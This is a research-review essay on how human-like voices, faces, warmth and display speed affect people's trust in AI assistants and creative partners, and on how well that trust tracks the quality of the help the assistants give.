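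Part of the penalty for instant answers came from seeing them next to an answer that was still being written. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and did so 5.6% of the time when both answers were new. That rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay shown beside a new answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay shown beside another replay. The effect for someone working with a single assistant would presumably be closer to the smaller figure.

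We can't tell from the compar:IA results whether voters rewarded apparent effort or just found unfolding text easier to follow. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, help with this because they collected separate ratings of comfort, quality, human-likeness and trustworthiness. They asked 297 people to imagine writing stories and business documents with an AI. Participants clicked a button to see the AI continue a passage, and the software randomly paired prepared texts with five ways of displaying them. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

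| Display | Comfortable to read | Quality | Human-like | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (160 words a minute) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Medium (600) | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Fast (6,000) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Backwards (600) | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Random order (600) | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The medium speed, slightly faster than most people read, scored highest for both comfort and quality. This fits the reading explanation better than the effort explanation, because the slow text looked the most laborious but was not rated highest for quality. People may still have given the slow text some credit for effort but lost patience with it. One participant said the slow display gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so suggested an accurate response.

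Slow and medium text seemed significantly more human-like than fast text, but not significantly more trustworthy. Trust was clearly lower only when the text appeared backwards or in random order, and one participant at first thought these displays were errors. Backwards and random text appeared at the same speed as medium text, so Zhou and colleagues' summary that speed is correlated with trustworthiness is misleading. Average trust in normal text did tend to be higher at the more human-like speeds, so there may be a small effect on trust.

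Participants also described differences in content that the display could not have caused. One said the faster versions "often lacked depth", and another said the random version "had a lot more creativity". However, participants only imagined they were writing, and none had to decide whether to keep the AI's text. People may examine a continuation more carefully when it is going into their own story.

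The quality ratings for medium and fast text differ by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, but this can be consistent with the large swing in votes on compar:IA. A vote records which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so if two answers are about equally good, a slight preference for the one that appears gradually can decide many votes.

### Watching a robot draw

Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues (2025), in *From Product to Producer*, tested whether a machine's work seems more creative when people see more of the creative process. At Aalto University in Finland, they showed 60 people still-life drawings and said that robots had drawn them autonomously. The robots were actually reproducing a human artist's drawings, which let the researchers choose drawings that people in an earlier test had found similarly creative and vary which participants saw which drawing at each stage.

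Participants first rated the creativity of two finished drawings. They then watched videos of lines appearing on the page, filmed from below so that the robot was hidden, and rated those drawings. Finally they watched two robots draw in front of them. Average creativity ratings rose from 48.3 out of 100 to 52.8 and then 58.5. The study did not measure whether participants trusted the robots or would rely on them.

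Everyone went through the stages in the same order so that seeing a robot would not influence ratings of the drawings shown on their own. However, some of the rise could have come from growing familiarity with the task. Showing different groups different amounts of the process would avoid both problems.

The wording of the question also makes it less clear that the rise was a mistake. Participants rated the creativity of "what you observe", which was a drawing at first and a robot making a drawing at the end. Someone could reasonably find the performance more creative than the picture. If participants had rated only the finished picture each time, a rise would have been better evidence that watching the process distorted their judgement of it.

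The robot's shape made no significant difference to the ratings. Drawings by a plotter, a simple machine that moves a pen across the page, averaged 54.4, while those by a jointed robotic arm averaged 52.0 (p = 0.059), so the more lifelike machine had no advantage. People found the arm more animate and more likeable, but not more intelligent. Within the final stage, people who liked a robot more also tended to give higher creativity ratings. Liking the robot may have improved their opinion of its work, or being impressed by its drawing may have made them like it more.

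Neither robot looks like a person, so we can't tell from the result what adding a face would do. Christian Guckelsberger, the senior author, says in Neuroscience News' *Seeing Is Believing* that making a system seem more creative without improving it might keep people engaged with a co-creative partner, but could also deceive them about its abilities. These participants only watched, so testing this would require people to draw with the robot and decide which of its lines to keep.

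## Experiments that vary both human-likeness and the quality of help

PenPal and the experiments on apparent effort did not deliberately vary the quality of the AI's work, so they could not test the strong reading, that ratings hardly depend on what the AI contributes. Testing it requires a human-like agent and a plain one, each giving good help to some people and poor help to others.

Such a design can also reveal a milder problem, in which people notice a human-like agent's poor work but penalise it less. For example, trust in a plain agent might be three points higher after good help than after poor help, while trust in a human-like agent is only one point higher. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of quality depends on the type of agent.

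### False clues in a human voice

Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024), in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, ran an experiment of this kind with 69 people, mostly young adults recruited around a university. In 20 teams of three or four, they worked over video calls on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Each curse followed a hidden rule, such as the octopus curse, which applied only if no gems in the chest were touching. Teams had 40 minutes to work out five rules and decode a secret word, a task with seven milestones.

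An experimenter introduced the Puzzle Master, an audio-only agent, as an AI assistant. It gave six clues at fixed times. Half the teams heard true clues, such as that the octopus rule was about the separation between gems, and half heard false ones, such as that it was about the gems' sizes. In each half, five teams heard a recording of a female voice actor and five heard a computer-generated voice with unnatural rhythm and intonation. The agent never replied to anyone, which made it a poor imitation of a teammate but ensured that both voices delivered exactly the same clues.

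Participants rated the agent after the puzzle. The table, calculated from the published regression results, shows how much higher each average rating was than the average for the robotic voice with unhelpful clues. The lowest and highest possible scores were 24 points apart for trust and 20 points apart for the other measures.

| Points above robotic voice, unhelpful clues | Robotic, helpful | Human, unhelpful | Human, helpful |
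|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 15.6 | 1.9 | 14.3 |
| Intelligence | 6.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Human-likeness | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Animacy (seeming to act of its own accord) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The results here contradict the strong reading. Unhelpful clues lowered perceived trustworthiness and intelligence (p < 0.001 for each), while voice had no detectable effect on perceived trustworthiness (p = 0.405) or intelligence (p = 0.183).

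Because of how the analysis coded the four conditions, those last two p-values compare the voices only among teams that heard unhelpful clues. This is the most useful comparison for studying overtrust, but it includes only ten teams. The results are compatible with a human voice lowering trust in an unhelpful adviser by about 3 points or raising it by about 7. So the quality of the clues mattered much more than the voice, but the voice may still have had some effect.

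The trust questionnaire also exaggerates the importance of the quality of help. Its six statements include "The Puzzle Master gave helpful clues" and one about whether the agent was deliberately misleading the team. Anyone who had found out that the clues were false would have to give low scores, so part of the 15.6-point difference shows only that people found out. The intelligence questionnaire is less circular because its items cover traits such as competence and knowledge, and it shows a smaller difference.

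There is also a hint of the milder problem in the intelligence ratings. Helpful clues raised the ratings by 6.5 points when the voice was robotic but by only 2.5 when it was human. This interaction could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), but we would expect it if a human voice made people more forgiving of bad clues. Westby and colleagues conclude that perceived intelligence depended on the contribution and not on the voice, but their experiment was too small to establish this.

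Westby and colleagues did find a significant interaction between voice and clue quality in how human the agent seemed. Helpful clues made the robotic voice seem more human and the human voice seem less so, and the robotic voice with helpful clues had the highest average rating. They suggest that people expected a human-sounding agent to struggle with a hard puzzle, as they did themselves, and a robotic one to know the answers. The puzzle was hard, since only three of the 20 teams finished, but the researchers did not measure expectations, so this explanation is a guess. The result complicates research that predicts trust from ratings of how human an agent seems, because those ratings may partly reflect how good its help was.

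After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had passed 1.4 more milestones than teams with false ones (p = 0.015). By the end the difference was 1.2 and no longer significant, partly because several misled teams progressed quickly once they realised that the agent was unhelpful. Some realised this when they heard a false clue about a step they had already solved, and others after repeatedly failing to make the clues work. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so a human voice might have made the false clues more convincing early on without affecting the final ratings. Voice made no detectable difference to progress at 30 minutes, but with five teams per condition, the experiment could detect only a large effect.

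### When people's ratings and choices diverge

Westby and colleagues asked people about their trust but did not record how often people followed the clues. An older experiment, reported in *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), measured both while people cooperated with an agent on a puzzle game. *Trust in interdependent and task-oriented human-computer cooperation* (Kulms, 2018) describes the game as similar to Tetris, with the person and the agent both contributing to the solution. The adviser was a computer, a virtual character or a human, and its advice was either good or mixed.

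People reported more trust in the more human-like advisers, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it. According to Westby and colleagues, players also requested more advice from good advisers, regardless of how human-like the advisers were.

This divergence has several possible explanations. Questionnaire ratings reflect an overall impression, which can include liking the agent, whereas a decision in the game is about one suggestion that the player can inspect. Someone may feel warmly towards a virtual character and still see that its suggested move leaves a gap in the puzzle. Giving a high rating also has no effect on the game, but following bad advice can lose it. Participants who guess that the researchers are interested in human-likeness may also adjust their ratings to match.

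Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, describe an investment game in which people preferred robotic partners with more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to them. After reviewing earlier work, they conclude that human-like design has an inconsistent and often small effect on trust, usually limited to what people report.

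People can also follow a source they say they distrust. In both experiments in *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details. The statement's supposed author was a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the false details misled people, even when the researchers drew participants' attention to how much they trusted the robot. A low trust rating therefore doesn't reliably show that someone is protected from bad information.

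So if people found the talking pencil more reliable, we should not assume that they would use more of its sketches. People can also rely on an agent too much even when human-likeness has not increased their overreliance, for example if they accept half of its bad suggestions whatever it looks like.

Most of the recent research cannot detect this kind of divergence. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Twenty-four measured trust only by asking people about it, and seven recorded behaviour.

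*Performance rather than reputation affects humans' trust towards an artificial agent* (2025) used another cooperative Tetris game and varied what 253 people heard about an agent beforehand and how well it then played. The researchers measured both how much people delegated to the agent and what they said about it. As the title indicates, performance mattered more than reputation. Although reputation is not a human-like cue, it shapes people's expectations before they have seen any work, as a friendly greeting does.

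### Trust that falls more slowly

Both puzzle experiments kept each agent's quality roughly constant. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) instead ran three experiments in which advice from a computer, an avatar or a human gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, which the researchers call *trust resilience*. The effect was larger when people were more uncertain.

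Resilient trust is different from ignoring errors. Suppose people's trust in two advisers, a computer and an avatar, starts at 6 out of 7, and both end up giving mostly wrong advice. If trust falls to 2 for the computer and 3 for the avatar, trust in the avatar is more resilient, but people have still noticed that its advice got worse. Someone who ignored the errors would still give it 6. So the finding is evidence for the milder problem, that people penalise poor work less, rather than for the strong reading.

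Whether a slower decline in trust is a problem depends on how good the advice is. An adviser that is right 70% of the time deserves some trust, and a person who gives up on it after two mistakes trusts it too little. A slower decline would then bring trust closer to what the adviser deserves. When nearly all the advice is wrong, the same slow decline leaves people trusting it too much.

Initial trust also matters, as Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) found in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*. People did sums or identified emotions in photographs of faces after seeing a partner's answer. The experimenters presented the partner as an AI, a social robot or another person. It answered the first 12 problems correctly, the next 12 wrongly and the last 12 correctly. Among the 156 people analysed, trust in the AI was higher than in the human during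 the first 12 problems, and it dropped more when the errors began. Trust in the human seemed more resilient partly because people had expected less of that partner.

Trust in the robot was generally between trust in the other two. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that a human-like body might therefore limit both excessive trust at first and excessive distrust later. But they report no significant difference in trust between the robot and either of the others, and participants saw only a picture of the robot.

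A later attempt to reproduce trust resilience, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (2024), mostly failed. Its 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The agent was a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and its accuracy fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each participant worked with all four agents, so experience with one may have affected how they judged the next. Resilience may still occur, but this result makes it risky to assume that a face will preserve people's trust in an agent.

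De Visser and colleagues also found that human-like behaviour meant to repair trust largely removed the differences between their agents. The talking pencil's apology after a rejected sketch is also an attempt to repair trust, and it might make people more forgiving of poor sketches, whatever the agent looks like. Rezwana and Maher could not test this because only their talking version responded to rejection.

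### Human-like speech that contains a warning

Carter and colleagues varied quality from one piece of advice to the next. This let them measure whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, which an average trust rating can't show. Their analysis covers 93 students who identified ships through a simulated periscope with the help of an automated adviser called SAM. SAM was right half the time, because it was always right in clear weather and never right in fog. Participants knew that it struggled in poor visibility, and they found out after each ship whether their answer was correct.

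The accuracy measure, *d′* (d-prime), compares how often people accepted correct advice with how often they accepted wrong advice. It is zero if they accepted both equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling correct advice from wrong. SAM appeared as a humanoid robot to some participants and as a camera lens to others. Stated trust averaged 4.93 for both, and *d′* was similar, at 3.06 for the robot and 2.87 for the lens. But participants did not rate the robot as more human than the lens, so this was a weak test of human-likeness.

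The comparison of voices was better. SAM spoke in a monotone, with randomly rising and falling inflections, or with inflections that showed whether it was certain. Both inflected voices seemed more human than the monotone.

| Average | Monotone | Random inflection | Informative inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Accuracy in accepting advice (*d′*) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |

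Random inflection made SAM seem more human but did not make people noticeably better at using its advice. People who heard informative inflection used the advice much better, and they improved further during the task. Carter and colleagues conclude that human-like features improve calibration only when they help people predict errors.

The size of the improvement is not surprising, because SAM's voice rose exactly when part of its advice was wrong, and the experimenters had taught people what this meant. A warning light could have conveyed the same information, and Carter and colleagues' theory predicts that it would have worked too. Applying the idea to creative work would be harder, because a writing agent that sounded hesitant about its weaker plot ideas would be useful only if it could identify them. If it hesitated at random to seem thoughtful, its voice would be as uninformative as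 SAM's random inflections.

Newer research with far more participants also suggests that making an agent seem human is not enough to raise trust. Reani and colleagues tested eight combinations of visual, identity and communication cues on more than 1,200 people. The cues changed how human the agent seemed but had no detectable direct effect on cognitive or affective trust. The researchers did not vary the quality of the help, so this result is relevant only to the weak reading.

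### A design assistant that praises its user

Liao (2025), in *Shaping Trust Through System Design*, studied a task closer to creative work. With a chatbot called AIDA, 56 people, none of them professional product designers, developed product ideas such as a washing machine that uses AI to customise its cycles. AIDA critiqued each idea for novelty, feasibility and sustainability, and the participant then revised it. Each participant used four versions of AIDA, with a different design brief for each.

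| Version | Appearance | "Performance" | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human avatar | Detailed feedback | Yes |
| 2 | Abstract icon | Detailed feedback | No |
| 3 | Human avatar | General feedback | No |
| 4 | Abstract icon | General feedback | Yes |

In Liao's study, higher "performance" means fuller explanation, not better ideas. In the example given, the detailed version discusses whether similar washing machines exist and whether people would accept this one, then advises the designer to emphasise its advantages. The general version gives a shorter critique but suggests adding predictive maintenance and automatic fabric detection. A designer looking for new ideas might well prefer the shorter one, so the study does not test whether people notice poor creative help.

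The empathetic versions asked how participants felt and responded warmly, with messages such as "You did a great job!", much like the talking pencil's closing praise. Participants trusted version 1 most and version 4 second most, even though version 4 had an abstract icon and gave general feedback. In a regression analysis, empathy had a clear positive effect on trust (coefficient 0.190, p < 0.001). The effects of detailed feedback (0.081, p = 0.082) and the avatar (0.056, p = 0.230) were less than half as large and uncertain.

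Liao also ran a conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature contributes to people's preferences. It gave nearly the opposite result, with feedback accounting for 49% of the importance, appearance for 45% and empathy for only 6%. Liao explains that regression measures statistical association, while conjoint analysis measures importance when people make trade-offs. This does not resolve the conflict, because participants rated the versions one after another, and dividing up the regression coefficients in the usual way would give empathy about 58% of the importance. Until this is explained, we can't be confident which feature mattered most.

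Using only four of the eight possible combinations creates another problem. The two empathetic versions pair the avatar with detailed feedback and the icon with general feedback, while the other two reverse the pairing. If people prefer an agent whose appearance matches the depth of its feedback, the results will look like an effect of empathy. For the same reason, the study can't show whether an avatar makes people more forgiving of general feedback, which would require testing all eight combinations.

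Liao suggests that empathy may compensate for poor performance. The high rating for version 4 supports this, but only for stated trust. The results are also preliminary, and Liao had not yet analysed the designs. If the warm version helped people produce better designs, perhaps by encouraging them to keep revising, some of the extra trust was deserved.

### Is poor creative help as easy to spot?

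The puzzle experiments are good evidence that people can avoid being misled by a human-like voice or face when the task exposes bad advice. The teams Westby and colleagues studied could try a false clue and watch it fail, and a player in a game like Tetris can see a bad move leave a gap. Many creative tasks don't give this kind of feedback. If an agent suggests a predictable twist for a detective story, the writer can use it, finish the story and never find out that another twist would have impressed readers more.

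Some evidence suggests that people are less discerning when they can't easily check the help. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions from ambiguous information, with random recommendations from robots. People often changed their minds when a robot disagreed, although the robots had introduced themselves as fallible. Human-like social behaviour increased trust modestly, mostly regardless of how human the robot looked. The experiments show that useless advice can influence people when its faults are hard to see, and that social behaviour can add to its influence. Since all the advice was random, they can't show how much more people would have trusted a good adviser.

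*Brains or Beauty* (2017) varied both the reliability and the physical attractiveness of virtual agents that people used to search for answers to questions. Attractiveness had more effect than reliability on how trustworthy and accurate people thought the agents were. Reliable agents also had to be attractive before people behaved in ways that showed trust. This is the opposite of Westby and colleagues' result and closer to the strong reading, although attractiveness is not the same as human-likeness. The results may differ because a person looking up an answer has less opportunity to discover a mistake than a team trying out a clue, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

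Creative work contains both obvious and hidden faults. A designer can immediately see that a sketch shows the wrong object, but may not know that a proposed feature is already on sale or that a chair leg will snap. Hidden faults can also take a long time to appear. Westby and colleagues' teams learned to distrust their adviser within 40 minutes, but a novelist may accept a plot idea and discover only five chapters later that it makes the ending impossible. The puzzle results probably carry over to obvious faults. The experiments on ambiguous decisions are a closer comparison for hidden faults, and they give more reason to worry about an agent's manner.

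## Large experiments and pooled results on human-like chatbots

Many of the experiments on creative and puzzle-solving partners had fewer than 100 participants. The evidence on human-like chatbots in general is much more extensive, and includes an experiment with 2,400 people and several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Most of it is not about creative work, so it can help show whether human-like cues raise trust, but not whether people's trust matches what an agent adds to a story or design.

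### What the meta-analyses found

*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) combines experiments from 142 papers, with 41,642 participants in total. The experiments made text chatbots more or less human-like by changing their social cues. On average, people responded better to the more human-like chatbots (*g* = 0.36).

The measure *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary, with a small correction for studies with few participants. An effect of 0.36 is a little under half a point on a seven-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3. About 64% of the people using the plain chatbot would score below the average for the human-like one, compared with 50% if the cues made no difference. This effect is small, and somewhat smaller than the difference between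 the two PenPal versions.

The average effect is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.44, but the effect for a particular chatbot could fall outside this range. Klein's method assumes that the true effect varies between studies, so some cues could have no effect and others a large one.

The average also combines effects on attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour. Klein found that human-like features improved these to different degrees and under different conditions. So 0.36 is not an estimate of the effect on trust, and still less of the effect on how much people rely on a chatbot's work.

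In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and human-like appearance, movement, personality and voice. The correlation was stronger for software than for physical robots, and when people interacted with the agent remotely. Both conditions apply to most writing and design assistants. However, the correlation was weaker when the agent collaborated with people than when it served them.

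That last result suggests that human-like traits may matter less for a creative partner than for a customer-service agent. Perhaps people who work alongside an agent get more chances to judge what it does. We can't be sure, because the studies weren't randomly assigned to one kind of relationship or the other, and the studies of collaborative agents may also have used different tasks and questionnaires.

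Older meta-analyses also found positive links. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 108 samples with 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, chatbots and similar agents. People who found an agent more human-like also tended to find it more intelligent (a correlation of 0.54) and to be more willing to use it (0.35). The correlation with trust was only 0.19, so perceived human-likeness accounted for less than 4% of the variation in trust. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) describes another meta-analysis, which found a medium-sized positive effect on trust across 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants.

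*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications on chatbots, supports the view that certain features make a chatbot seem human, which in turn increases trust. One of those features is intelligence. Trust in a chatbot that seemed intelligent because it gave good answers would therefore count as evidence that human-like features increase trust, even though good answers are a sound reason to trust a chatbot.

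### Small talk and a trust game

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in total. All participants chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, and knew they were talking to an AI.

The first study, with 1,100 people in ten countries, tested a single version of the chatbot. About 68% of participants rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious. But fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it replied. The percentages from the open question are rough, because a language model sorted the answers and even the human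 coders who checked it often disagreed. Sorting errors probably don't explain a gap as large as the one between 75% and 0.5%, though. Some people may have called the chatbot conscious only because a questionnaire raised the idea.

The second study was the experiment. The researchers recruited 400 people in each of six countries and randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined two factors:

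| Factor | Less human-like | More human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Design characteristics | Robot emoji, neutral tone, consistently fast replies | Human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal tone with emojis, replies of varying speed and length |
| Conversational sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks social follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

PenPal's pencil mixed both factors, since it had a face and a voice but also asked for feedback and apologised.

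On a five-point scale, participants rated the most human-like version 0.386 points higher for human-likeness than the least human-like one. The design changes alone added 0.204 points and the sociable conversation alone added 0.181, so their combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change significantly.

People also engaged more with the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25, where *d* is a measure much like *g*). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report this figure for the number of messages sent, but the graph they cite shows message length, so it is not entirely clear which measure the figure describes. Either way, the increase need not mean that people enjoyed the chat more, because the sociable versions asked follow-up questions, which people usually answer.

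The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a game played for real money. Each participant received 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI then decided how much to give back. Someone who sent 60 points kept 40, and the AI received 180. If the AI returned half, the participant finished with 130 points, but if it returned nothing, they had only 40.

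People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002, p = 0.969). Each group had about 600 people, so the true difference is unlikely to exceed about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction.

However, the game tests whether people expect the AI to share, which is different from expecting it to give good advice or draw a useful sketch. The researchers also told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points. A player who wants only that would return nothing, so the instruction may have outweighed anything people had inferred from a friendly chat. But the questionnaire asked whether people trusted the AI and believed its information, and those answers did not rise significantly either.

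Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because perceived competence also stayed the same. In their view, human-likeness increases trust only when people also see the AI as competent and as sharing their goals. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because they never varied the chatbot's competence.

### Brazil and Japan

The overall averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the AI when its design was human-like. They were also more engaged, more inclined to use it again and more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but little sociability reduced reported trust and made people less inclined to use the AI again or see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and so notice sooner when one seems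 inauthentic.

They also warn that these analyses were exploratory and do not support firm conclusions about any country. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the analyses could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. They compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If human-like design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be significant by chance.

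Participants in Japan, India and Egypt also did not perceive the most human-like version as significantly more human than the plain one, which makes it harder to attribute the Japanese results to human-likeness. The abstract is less cautious than the warning, since it calls the effects "culturally contingent" and draws lessons for regulation. A larger study would need to test directly whether the effects in Brazil and Japan differ.

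### Separating warmth from competence

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's competence in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 115 people, mostly students, each put 18 queries to the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, for more than 2,000 interactions in total. For 58 people, instructions to the model set its warmth and its competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, the instructions varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

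The table shows how much average ratings rose on a seven-point scale between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Quality raised | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. This is close to the weak reading, in which human-like cues raise ratings but good work raises them more. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without detectably increasing trust, much like the changes in the six-country experiment.

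Warmth and competence did not interact significantly in their effect on trust (p = 0.900). Warmth seemed to raise trust somewhat, by about the same amount whether the chatbot was competent or not. This is evidence against the idea that human-likeness raises trust only when a chatbot is competent, although 58 people may be too few to reveal a modest interaction. It also suggests that people still noticed poor answers when the chatbot was warm.

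The experiment probably made differences in competence easy to see. Each person encountered all nine combinations and answered questions about warmth and competence throughout, so they could compare a capable chatbot with one instructed to perform badly, which a writer with a single assistant cannot do. Instructions about warmth may also have changed what the chatbot said, not just how it said it, for instance by making it agree or explain more. Cognitive empathy may affect content too, because an agent that understands what a writer is trying to do may well give more useful suggestions.

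Kadambi and colleagues say in their abstract that personal topics amplified the effects, which would matter for creative work because it is subjective. In their main analysis, however, topic explained little, and no difference between any two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, instead separated different kinds of trust. They showed 270 Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant displayed either one function or three, with or without a short explanation of its output. After correction for multiple tests, neither the number of functions nor the explanation significantly affected how human the assistant seemed or how much people trusted it. The informative results therefore come from comparing participants' ratings with one another.

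People who found the assistant more human-like were more likely to think it had their interests at heart, even after the researchers accounted for its perceived intelligence. A difference of one standard deviation in human-likeness was associated with a difference of 0.34 in perceived benevolence. The figures for honesty and ability were 0.07 and 0.02, and neither was significant. Perceived intelligence was linked to all three, most strongly to ability (0.65).

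These are correlations, but they show why a single trust score can mislead. Perceived reliability is closer to ability than to benevolence. If a questionnaire combines ability and benevolence, a friendly sketching agent could score higher on trust because people think it means well, even if they don't expect its next sketch to be any better.

The 2026 review by Abramson and colleagues includes one study in which warmth earned more trust than competence when the chatbot was human-like, but less when it was machine-like. If this holds for creative partners, a face or a name could change what people base their trust on, even if it does not raise trust overall. Kadambi and colleagues could not test this because they varied the chatbot's behaviour but not its appearance.

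### Why the pooled effect and the null result can both hold

Part of the answer is that the studies average different outcomes. In the six-country experiment, perceived human-likeness rose by about 0.32 standard deviations and engagement by 0.25, while the amount of money entrusted barely changed. Averaging these three results gives a positive effect of about 0.19, even though trust barely changed. Klein's average could likewise be positive even if trust changed less than other responses.

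What people say can also differ from what they choose, as it did in Kulms and Kopp's puzzle game. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because reported trust did not rise significantly in the six-country experiment either.

Some of the remaining difference comes from relying on correlations. Blut and colleagues measured how human an agent seemed to people, rather than how human its design was. People who liked AI, or whose agent performed well, could have both seen the agent as more human and trusted it more. The studies of human-like design that Abramson and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern. The four experiments had mixed results, including several null ones, while a survey of people who already used voice assistants found that those who saw their assistant as more human trusted its integrity more.

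Even if the correlation of 0.19 were entirely causal, raising human-likeness by 0.32 standard deviations, as in the six-country experiment, would raise trust by only about 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.16, so its null result does not contradict the correlation. This calculation assumes that cues affect trust only by making an agent seem human, which conflicts with the social-actors account. The calculation also cannot explain Klein's result, because Klein included only experiments.

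Publication bias could have inflated Klein's average. The datasets averaged about 209 people, and a study of that size with two equal groups needs a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations to reach significance. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be too large. Klein reduced this risk by also searching for unpublished work. Blut and colleagues found no sign of bias when they plotted their results by sample size, but 8 of the 23 relationships they checked failed another test, which calculates how many missing null results would overturn a finding. Bias may therefore account for some of the pooled effect, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for all of it.

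Other experiments have found that people can see an agent as more human without trusting it more. Haresamudram and colleagues showed people videos of a robot or a smart speaker with one of four voices. Both body and voice changed how human the agent seemed, but neither significantly affected trust. Reani and colleagues found a similar result when they tested eight combinations of cues. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional AI products, with one in each pair described in human-like terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. However, they judged the products only from descriptions and did not use them.

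The size of the difference between versions may also matter. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points, while raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.06. Coldness may reduce trust in an agent more than extra friendliness increases it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even their plainest version may have been friendly enough. Adding conversation to PenPal's button-only version is a much bigger change than making a chatbot chattier.

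Finally, participants in the six-country experiment had little reason to depend on the AI, because they only made small talk with it about food for a few minutes. They had no problem for it to solve or work that it could spoil. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues accept that their results may not apply when people want medical or financial advice, or emotional support. People doing creative work may also accept an AI's contributions too readily, but participants in this experiment had no contributions to accept.

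## What people say the AI contributed, compared with records of the work

People can't judge how much to trust an agent unless they know what it contributed. Writers will underestimate an agent if they remember its best ideas as their own, and overestimate it if they blame themselves for its mistakes. Several recent studies asked people what an AI had contributed, and some compared the answers with logs of the work.

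### Remembering whose idea it was

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember which ideas and sentences came from an AI. They asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. Participants took their ideas from a chatbot for half the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half.

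About a week later, participants saw these sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the sentence were their own or came with the AI's support. The table shows how often they were right, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
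| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

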